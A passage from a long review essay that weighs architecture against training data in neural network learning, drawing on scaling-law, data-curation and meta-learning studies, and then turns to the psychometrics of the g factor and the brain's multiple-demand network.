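### A cheaper learner or a different one?

Merrill and colleagues also built a large hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer that its developers had trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU with 49% fewer tokens. To find out whether such savings grow, they trained both designs in seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data. They described the loss of each design with the formula

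L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as N and D grow, and A and B are constants.

The exponents of the two designs were too close to tell apart. With both fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so small, this 12% difference corresponds to a large difference in the amount of text needed. If the other constants were equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Merrill and colleagues estimate savings of 1.3 to 1.9 times, depending on size. For average loss, then, the hybrid is the same general kind of learner but needs less text, as the convergence claim predicts.

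The change from older recurrent networks to transformers was different. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the designs appeared to have different exponents. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold saving to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, out of the 3,360-fold total they can account for since 2012.

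These totals are rough. The networks in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the projections in an earlier version of the study span about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that someone might find better settings for LSTMs. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, it is misleading to say that architecture affects only the amount of compute needed, because a network that needs hundreds of times as much will in practice never learn what the more efficient one learns.

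### Improvements in data since 2019

Patel and Han (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a language model, and a public collection of text. They trained a model with every recipe on every collection and scored the results on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated that better data had cut the compute needed to match older results by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

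They also asked whether the best recipes needed the best data to show their value. A simple rule, in which each recipe and each data collection adds a fixed number of points to the score regardless of what it is paired with, accounted for 88% of the variation in their grid of scores. Improvements in recipes and data therefore worked mostly independently.

Patel and Han's results differ from those of Gundlach and colleagues mostly because the two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so their study begins after the largest architectural saving that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two studies roughly agree about changes to the transformer after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues undid several of these changes at once, including newer ways of recording the position of words, and found that all such changes together gave a saving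 of less than 10-fold. Data may have mattered more than architecture since 2019 because the field had already found a good architecture.

Patel and Han warn that their networks were very small and that careful selection of data may help large networks less. They also think their measure undervalues work on architecture, much of which has gone into keeping very large training runs from breaking down. Their benchmarks are also too narrow to test the breadth claim well. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including patents, computer code and parliamentary debates, did worse than an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Greater variety did not help a small model answer English multiple-choice questions, though it might have helped with patents.

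Most of the newer collections are selected from the same huge archive of web pages, so the gain comes largely from choosing better among existing texts rather than from the new sources of data that Morris emphasises.

In the *DataComp-LM* benchmark (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fix the networks and the training recipe, and participants compete only on the training text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, *DataComp-LM* claims a 10-fold gain in efficiency for its best collection, but most older web collections are within 3-fold of one another. Nvidia has since built the Nemotron-CC collection by filtering web pages and having a language model rewrite some of them. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's finding that a model with 8 billion parameters scored 3 points higher after training on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC than after training on the same amount of *DataComp-LM* text.

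But Allen-Zhu's own plain transformer beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points with the same data, size and number of tokens. Careful tuning of the training procedure helped nearly as much as the better dataset did, so a comparison between two designs means little unless researchers have tuned both equally well.

### Training that teaches a network to learn

Overall scores don't show how data produces a particular ability. Three older studies looked at this more closely, each in a network that learns something new after training.

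In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind asked when a network starts to learn from examples in its prompt. They trained networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character for the network to label. The network could succeed by memorising every character's label during training, or by finding the same character among the eight and copying its label.

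Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the characters were new and had arbitrary labels, so only the examples could help. In the other, the examples didn't include the character in question, so only memory could help.

Chan and colleagues then changed the statistics of the training data while keeping the network the same. When the same character tended to appear several times within a sequence, as a person's name does in a news story, the network learned to use the examples. When characters were spread evenly, it memorised them. Training on more characters also made the network rely more on the examples. One ability usually grew at the expense of the other, but the network acquired both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as is true of words in human languages.

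The researchers also trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on the data that had worked best. These networks never learned to use the examples, so in this experiment the ability required both suitable data and a suitable architecture. Later work weakened the conclusion about architecture. *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (Ivan Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a wide range of designs, including recurrent ones, and found that all of them could learn from examples in the prompt under some conditions. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) found that the ability can also fade if training continues, as the network comes to rely on memorised labels.

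Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed its training curriculum. They studied systematic generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. For example, someone who knows what "skip" and "jump twice" mean will also understand "skip twice". Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks don't reliably do this.

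Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on a long stream of small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one task "dax" might stand for a red circle, and another word might mean that the previous circle should appear three times. The network saw a few examples and had to interpret a new combination of words. The meanings changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. To do well on new tasks, the network had to learn how to work out the meanings of words from examples and combine them.

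People who tried such a task were right about 80% of the time. After Lake and Baroni included typical human errors in its training, the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. Ordinary training on one fixed language did not give the same architecture this ability. But Lake and Baroni's network still failed when answers had to be longer than any it had practised, or when sentences had a new kind of structure. Tim Woydt and colleagues (2025) argue that it succeeds only within a very narrow set-up. The experiment shows that a curriculum can produce a skill in a standard network, but Lake and Baroni had to design the curriculum around that skill.

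DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) used a far more varied set of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, trained on a vast number of computer-generated tasks with hidden rules in a simulated three-dimensional world. For example, touching one object with another might turn both into something new. AdA had several attempts at each task, so it could do better by using the early attempts to discover the rules and the later ones to exploit them. After training, AdA could solve unfamiliar tasks designed by people, and it improved over its attempts about as quickly as human players did.

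The team then removed or changed parts of the system one at a time:

- Curriculum: AdA learned much better when a program picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it than when it received tasks at random.
- Memory: A transformer that could look back over earlier attempts did better than simpler recurrent memories.
- Scale: Larger networks and longer memories helped. So did a larger pool of tasks, and larger networks gained more from it.

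AdA's ability to adapt therefore depended on its architecture, size and curriculum together. All its tasks took place in one simulated world with the same physics and kinds of object, so its success is evidence of rapid learning within a large family of related tasks. Alexander Nikulin and colleagues (2023) later released XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified two-dimensional version that researchers can run with little computing power.

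### Does the order of the material matter?

AdA's curriculum changed which tasks it practised as well as when it practised them. Many researchers have tested the effect of order alone in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears and reads while growing up.

Training on easy text before hard text was one of the most popular ideas in the first competition, in 2023. The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest gains. The winning entry instead changed the transformer's architecture so that each layer could draw selectively on earlier layers. The competition strictly limits the amount of data, which favours an architecture that learns more from each word.

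*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Kairong Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why ordering the training text often fails. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a network's parameters as training goes on, so if the best text comes last, each example of it changes the network least. Luo and colleagues shrank the adjustments less and averaged several late checkpoints. With these changes, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on better text later scored 1.64% higher on standard benchmarks than one trained on the same text in random order.

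Developers of large models already save much of their best training data for a late stage called mid-training. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, this stage raised the transformer's mathematics score from 23.3 to 59.8 and the hybrid's from 27.0 to 61.2. The extra training had roughly ten times the effect of the difference between the designs. But mid-training introduces new data, so most of the gain could come from the data itself rather than its timing.

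Order may matter little for ordinary text because a language model gets some credit at every step. It can learn common words before grammar, and grammar before arguments, even if they arrive mixed together. Many of AdA's tasks, like the lamp puzzle, gave no partial credit.

### Do different networks form the same picture of the world?

If data determines what a network learns, networks of different designs should resemble one another internally as well as in their answers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks are becoming more alike as they improve. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, so researchers can compare those numbers to see which inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision networks and their captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision network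 placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the listed captions belonged to the listed pictures.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, even though they had learned only from text. Huh and colleagues think both kinds of network are approaching the same statistical model of the world that pictures and words represent. However, agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement partly hidden by noise, or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

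*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise when networks get larger, even if the networks have not become more alike. Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by checking how similar the networks would seem if the inputs were matched at random. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared, but different networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours.

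Two models could have the same nearest neighbours for every item and still differ in ability. For example, a recurrent network and a transformer could both place "Paris" near "Rome" while only one of them could find a number in a phone book. Huh and colleagues' result also does not fit well with Betker's statement that a model's behaviour comes from its dataset and nothing else. The vision networks and language models learned from very different datasets, so if they still become alike, the cause is more likely to be the world that both datasets describe, or something that the networks have in common.

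### How much of the data claim survives

The convergence claim holds up fairly well for average scores on common benchmarks, among designs that already work. It does not hold for everything a network can learn, since recurrent networks and transformers fail at different tasks after the same training. The exceptions found so far are quite specific, and hybrid designs remove many of them. They still matter for generality, because looking something up and keeping track of changes are useful in almost every domain.

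Selecting better training material has produced large gains, which supports half of the curriculum claim. The other half, that order matters, has much weaker support outside tasks with sparse rewards. The breadth claim is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly because most studies of training data use a small set of similar benchmarks. Chan and colleagues came closer by increasing the number of different characters in the training data. The network then began to learn from examples, but they tested only one kind of task.

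Nearly all these experiments also compare architectures that engineers already knew to work. Few people will spend $100,000 on a design that has done badly in small trials, and modern recurrent networks reached the large trials only after years of improvement. Researchers may reject good designs because of small trials. Allen-Zhu found that adding direct links between neighbouring words to a model with 8 billion parameters reduced the training text it needed by about 30%, while adding less than 0.2% more parameters. In earlier experiments with a tenth as much text or less, the benefit had mostly been too small to distinguish from chance. The similarity among today's leading designs is therefore weak evidence about the designs that researchers have abandoned or not yet tried.

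## What correlations between human test scores show

Researchers can train different neural networks on the same data, but they can't run the equivalent experiment on people, so they have mostly had to compare individuals with one another. Psychologists have done this with mental tests for more than a century. In 1904, Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and this has held up very well. For example, people who are good at defining words tend to be good at picturing how a shape would look from another side. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

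Correlations measure how closely scores on two tests are related. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. A negative correlation means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and the correlations between all 55 pairs of tests were positive. Gopnik's claim that different kinds of intelligence interfere with each other might suggest that some would be negative, but ordinary mental tests don't measure the kind of exploring she has in mind.

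### From a table of correlations to a g factor

Factor analysis uses a small number of underlying variables, called factors, to summarise a table of correlations. The simplest version treats each test score as a mixture of one factor that all the tests share and a part specific to that test. A test's correlation with the shared factor is called its loading. If this model is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

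Suppose that three tests have these (invented) correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The square of vocabulary's loading is the product of its two correlations divided by the remaining correlation, or 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. Dividing vocabulary's correlation with each of the other tests by 0.8 gives their loadings, which are 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for mental rotation. A test's squared loading is the share of the variance in its scores (how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. The shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average.

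Real tests give similar figures. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, report that g usually accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance in a varied set of tests, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40% to 60%. The pattern also holds outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) reanalysed 97 samples totalling 52,340 people and found that the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. A single factor emerged directly in 71 of the samples. Most of the others produced several correlated factors, which in turn yielded one general factor.

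Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. This is a theorem, so finding g adds nothing to the finding that the tests correlate positively. The size of g, however, is a real discovery. If the correlations had averaged 0.05, there would still be a g factor, but it would account for very little of the variation in scores.

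### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

With only three tests, a single factor can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit them all, and with real tests it usually doesn't. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, because both use verbal skills that a mental rotation test doesn't.

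Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for seven separate "primary mental abilities" instead of one general factor. But these abilities correlated with one another, which brought back a general factor one level up. Raymond Cattell then distinguished fluid ability, which people use on problems where prior knowledge is little help, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they have learned. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025), fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows.

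The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines these ideas in three layers. The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities, such as associative memory. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, crystallised knowledge, short-term memory, processing speed and visual-spatial ability. The top layer is g. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* counts nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones, while *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) counts about 16 broad ones. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory. Some AI researchers have borrowed its list of abilities to define AGI.

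Some broad abilities are more closely related to g than others. Fluid reasoning is nearly indistinguishable from g statistically, whereas processing speed correlates with it less strongly. Two people with the same overall score can have quite different strengths and weaknesses. The hierarchy describes very well which abilities go together but, as *From Checklists to Clusters* observes, it doesn't explain why.

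### What g predicts

Psychologists have long treated g as one of the best predictors of success at work, but recent estimates of its correlation with job performance are much lower than the older figure they used to quote. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16. Measures of job performance are unreliable, and employers can usually observe the performance of only the applicants they hired, who tend to differ less than the whole applicant pool. Correcting for these problems raised the correlation to 0.22.

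A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced it to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the lack of data on applicants who weren't hired. According to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society of workplace psychologists, the 2022 results suggest that structured interviews may predict performance better. Other specialists still defend the tests, including Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

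If ability and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more able of two randomly chosen employees is also the better performer about 57% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, the figure would be 67%.

The link with schooling is stronger. *Types of Intelligence and Academic Performance* reports a correlation of 0.367 across 27 studies with 42,061 people, though this figure combines more than one type of intelligence. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g also predicts income, health and longevity. So g captures something that matters outside exams, but a score can predict these outcomes without measuring a single property of the person.

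### A common cause, or a summary?

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the choice with two comparisons. Readings from several cheap thermometers rise and fall together because one real quantity, temperature, affects them all. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Psychologists disagree about whether g is more like temperature or more like the index.

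Most researchers have thought g is like temperature. On this view, people differ in some attribute that affects their performance on every test. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have proposed mental speed or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it might reflect the speed of mental operations rather than being a mental process itself. That speed could affect all of a person's abilities, much as a computer's clock speed affects all its programs.

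No candidate has won general agreement. Kovacs and Conway mention one promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter (the wiring that connects distant regions), but it accounts for only about 10% of the variance in g.

### Thomson's sampling theory

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any common cause. He supposed that the mind has many independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

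Suppose there are 100 elements. People differ in how strong each element is, and a person's strength in one gives no clue to their strength in any other. A test score is the sum of 50 elements picked at random. The correlation between two such tests follows in a few steps:

1. Each of the 50 elements in the first test has an even chance of being in the second as well, so the two tests share 25 elements on average.
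2. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 50. The two tests vary together only through the shared elements, which gives them a covariance of 25.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 25 / 50 = 0.5.

The overlap varies a little by chance from pair to pair, but it will usually be between 20 and 30 elements, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

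Suppose a researcher gives people four of these tests and calculates the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. When every correlation is 0.5, this component explains (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 62.5% of the variance. With 12 tests, it would still explain 54%. This imaginary mind has no general ability, but these figures are as high as those from real tests.

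The researcher's general factor would still measure something, because people who score high on it would tend to have a high total across the 100 elements. But that total is a sum of unrelated strengths, and no part of the mind corresponds to it.

Sampling theory supports the view that the mind is a set of narrow specialists less than it may seem to. In Thomson's model, the expected correlation between two tests equals the share of the elements that each test uses. If each test used only 10 of the 100 elements, two tests would share one element on average, and their expected correlation would be 0.1. The model matches real data only if each element contributes to roughly half of all tests, which makes the elements themselves fairly general.

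Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of g, objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must have a lot in common. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure these findings are robust.

### The mutualism model

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

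dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is the speed at which it is growing.
- aᵢ is the ability's own growth rate.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. It depends on a person's genes and environment.
- Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability i gets from ability j. The sum Σ runs over all the other abilities.

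Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives from the others, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose there are two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and M is 0.25 in both directions. Someone whose limits are both 15 ends up at 20 in both. Someone whose limits are 30 for vocabulary and 15 for reasoning ends up at 36 and 24. The second person has the same reasoning limit as the first but reasons better because of a better vocabulary. If the two limits are uncorrelated across the population and vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 0.47.

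When all abilities help one another equally, the model predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor with equal loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues add that a few weak links between abilities are enough to make all the correlations positive, even if some of the links are harmful. Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three, whereas mutual help should take years to build up the correlations. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

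### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway revived Thomson's idea in 2016 and proposed what some of the shared elements are. In their theory, every test uses specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and block out distractions. They attribute most of the overlap to executive processes because many different tests require them.

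The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Thomson added them up, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway treat executive processes as a bottleneck. In a simplified version, a person solves a problem only if they stay on task and have the right specific skill. Suppose someone has the skill for 90% of the verbal problems and 50% of the spatial ones. If they stay on task 95% of the time, they solve about 86% of the verbal problems and 48% of the spatial ones. If they stay on task only 40% of the time, their excellent verbal skill can't make up for it, and they solve 36% and 20%.

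Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that correlations between tests are weaker among people with higher ability, which a simple common cause doesn't predict. The bottleneck would explain this finding, because if such people rarely lose track of a problem, differences in their scores come mainly from their specific skills. It would also explain why a person's worst performance on a task predicts g better than their best.

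Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status. Nobody has a high income *because* of their high socioeconomic status, since the status is only a summary of income, education and the like. But Kovacs and Conway do propose domain-general mechanisms, and deny only that a single one is at work in every test. A defender of g replied in the same journal issue with *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Someone who mainly wants to know whether the mind has any general-purpose mechanisms may find that the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

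### Attempts to tell the theories apart

More correlations between test scores won't show which explanation is right. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2009 proof by David Bartholomew and colleagues that no statistical method can distinguish a general factor from Thomson's sampling model, and the mutualism model can produce the same correlations too. Researchers therefore need to observe how abilities change over time or intervene to change them.

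Mutualism makes the clearest prediction about change, which is that being good at one thing should speed up growth in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the results better than one based on g.

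Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, suspect that Kievit and colleagues' result is a statistical illusion. Kievit and colleagues in effect compared people who started with the same reasoning score, but every test score includes some luck. If two people get the same reasoning score and one has a much larger vocabulary, that person probably reasons better than the score suggests and was unlucky on that test. Their score will tend to rise at the next test even if vocabulary doesn't improve reasoning.

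A similar dispute followed in 2026. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to connect pieces of information, reinforce each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. Only the original method suggested that either ability boosts the other, and in their analysis only learning boosted intelligence. In two of the other analyses they reversed the order of time, which should change the sign of a genuine effect, but the sign stayed the same. A model with no direct influence between the abilities fitted the data very well. Mutualism may still be true, but these studies are weak evidence for it.

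*Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether abilities that are correlated across children also grow together. The researchers tested 425 young people aged about 4 to 17 twice, a year apart. The average correlation was 0.541 between different abilities, but only 0.147 between *gains* in those abilities. Much of the first correlation comes from older children being better at everything. After the researchers removed the effects of age and gender, the correlations were about 0.155 and 0.055. Some of the tests also measured gains very unreliably, which pushes correlations towards zero. Still, the results give little support to the idea that one general ability grows in each child and improves the others.

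The rise in average scores during the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect, was also uneven across tests. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on some tests of fluid reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. *To g or Not to g* describes a continuing debate over whether such gains are "hollow", meaning that people got better at particular tests without becoming more intelligent. Defenders of g can attribute the uneven gains to specific abilities. But then whatever raised scores over time is different from whatever makes people's scores correlate at one time.

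Experiments have given process overlap theory some support. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people solved reasoning puzzles while a second task occupied part of their working memory. Their scores fell when the second task required executive control, but not when it only filled their storage for sounds or images. This suggests that reasoning depends more on control of attention than on storage, though a defender of g could say that executive control is the common cause.

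*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* gives that answer some support. Its analysis found that a single factor could account for differences across several executive tasks, and it concluded that this factor reflects only how fast people take in information. If people's executive processes differ mainly in one kind of speed, that seems to fit Jensen's proposal better than Kovacs and Conway's account of several separate processes.

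Genetic studies have the same ambiguity. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* used a genetic g factor based on seven mental traits. This factor was associated with 15 of 20 outside traits but could not fully account for the genetic links with some of them, such as educational attainment and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Shared genes might act through one common cause or affect many of Thomson's elements. Van der Maas and colleagues think that a common cause, sampling and mutual help may all contribute, and nothing published since rules this out.

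### Differences between people and the abilities they share

Even a complete explanation of g would leave much of the dispute about general intelligence unresolved, because g describes differences between people. In an example from Kovacs and Conway, the test data support the inference that if John does better than most people on vocabulary, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation, but they do not show that he uses the same ability for both. If everyone but one person died, the survivor could think as well as before, but g would no longer exist because there would be no differences between people to describe.

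Correlations between test scores can't establish whether people have a general reasoning mechanism. Thomson's imaginary people have a strong g factor but no such mechanism. If people instead did all their thinking with the same general-purpose mechanism and differed only in what they had happened to practise, their scores on different tests might not correlate at all. To find out what happens inside a person, researchers have to study brains, the effects of injury and the results of training.

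This method also can't detect tasks at which everyone fails. If everyone who takes a test scores zero, there are no differences to correlate, and the test can't affect g. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve would be such a case if he is right that nobody could learn to see well through it. People could fail at any number of such tasks without changing the correlations between the tests that psychologists use. The strength of g is therefore not evidence about whether people can learn almost anything, as Hassabis claims and LeCun denies. Some other animals also show positive correlations between mental tests. Even if bats had a g factor as strong as ours, it wouldn't show whether a bat could learn chess.

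## General-purpose and specialised mechanisms in the human mind

Cognitive scientists study how an individual mind works by looking for the mechanisms behind mental tasks and asking how many kinds of task each one serves. A mind could contain both domain-general mechanisms, which contribute to many unrelated kinds of task, and domain-specific mechanisms, or modules, which each serve one kind, such as recognising faces.

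Working memory is the best-known candidate for a domain-general mechanism. A person adding 47 and 38 mentally has to remember that the units came to 15 while adding the tens, and a person reading a long sentence has to remember how it began. Another candidate is cognitive control, the ability to keep attention and action directed at a goal. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes how this ability can fail in patients with major frontal lobe damage, who may break a rule they fully understand.

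*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of people with frontal damage, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia. These patients did worse than healthy people on several classic tests of cognitive control, such as sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence. A single general weakness therefore seems to underlie several of their difficulties. They still did worse on tests of multitasking after the same adjustment, so cognitive control is probably more than one ability.

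### A network that responds to many kinds of difficulty

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, coined the term "multiple-demand network" for a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active when almost any task gets harder. Much of the early evidence came from averaging many people's brain scans, which can mislead. If arithmetic and memory activated two separate, adjacent spots in every brain, but the exact positions varied from person to person, the average would show one blurred patch that appeared to serve both.

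Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this problem by analysing each volunteer's brain separately. The volunteers did easy and hard versions of seven tasks, which included adding numbers, remembering positions in a grid and suppressing a habitual response. The researchers used one task to find the regions that responded to difficulty, then checked the same regions during the other six. Most of them responded more strongly to the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. Neighbouring language regions responded weakly or not at all, so a general rise in brain activity can't explain the result.

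According to *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, later scans of 449 people located the core of the network more precisely, in 10 of the 180 regions on each side of the cortex, with weaker shared activity in another 17. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, found much the same pattern when people planned routes through a maze. Two macaques that did a simpler version showed a partial match, though only one had strong activity in the parietal lobe. Because the monkeys did only one kind of task, this experiment can't show by itself that the same regions serve many tasks in macaques.

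Duncan and his colleagues think the network assembles a temporary model of what to look for, which rule applies and which response is correct in the current task. To do this, the network would have to combine information from many specialised regions, which would explain why it is spread out but strongly interconnected. Recordings from monkeys fit this idea, since many neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes change what they respond to when the task changes. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that flexible machinery of this kind lets people solve problems that neither evolution nor experience prepared them for, such as replacing a missing ingredient in a recipe.

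However, a shared brain region is weaker evidence than a shared mechanism. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region could serve every task either because each of its neurons is flexible or because it contains many differently specialised groups of neurons. The two can look alike in a brain scan because each point combines the activity of a great many neurons. *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* reports that the network represents rules differently depending on whether they concern sounds or pictures. Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, report that some very general demands reduce activity in the network.

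### Evidence from brain damage

A brain region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so studies of brain damage are a better test of whether the task needs the region. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited parts of the cortex. They used scans of healthy volunteers to map the multiple-demand network and the language network, then estimated how much of each network each patient had lost. They also estimated how far each patient's fluid intelligence had fallen by comparing scores on two puzzle tests with those expected from the patient's age and reading ability.

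| Correlation with the amount of damage | Multiple-demand network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, compared with the estimate before damage | −0.304 | 0.043 |
| Verbal fluency, after allowing for fluid intelligence | 0.171 | −0.275 |

Only the two negative correlations were statistically significant. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, and those with more damage to the language network had more difficulty listing words that begin with a given letter. A correlation of −0.304 is modest, since the damage accounts for about 9% of the variation in patients' losses. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) had already linked the multiple-demand regions to fluid intelligence, but in the same 80 patients, so the two results are not independent. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence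 revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) reports that, in a larger group of 241 patients, lower scores on the g factor were associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the white matter connecting them.

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, got a different result. They gave 12 visual puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, patients with left frontal damage 7.7 and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted the score. They also tried to repeat a strong correlation that the 2010 study had found in nine patients with parietal damage, but in their larger group it was close to zero.

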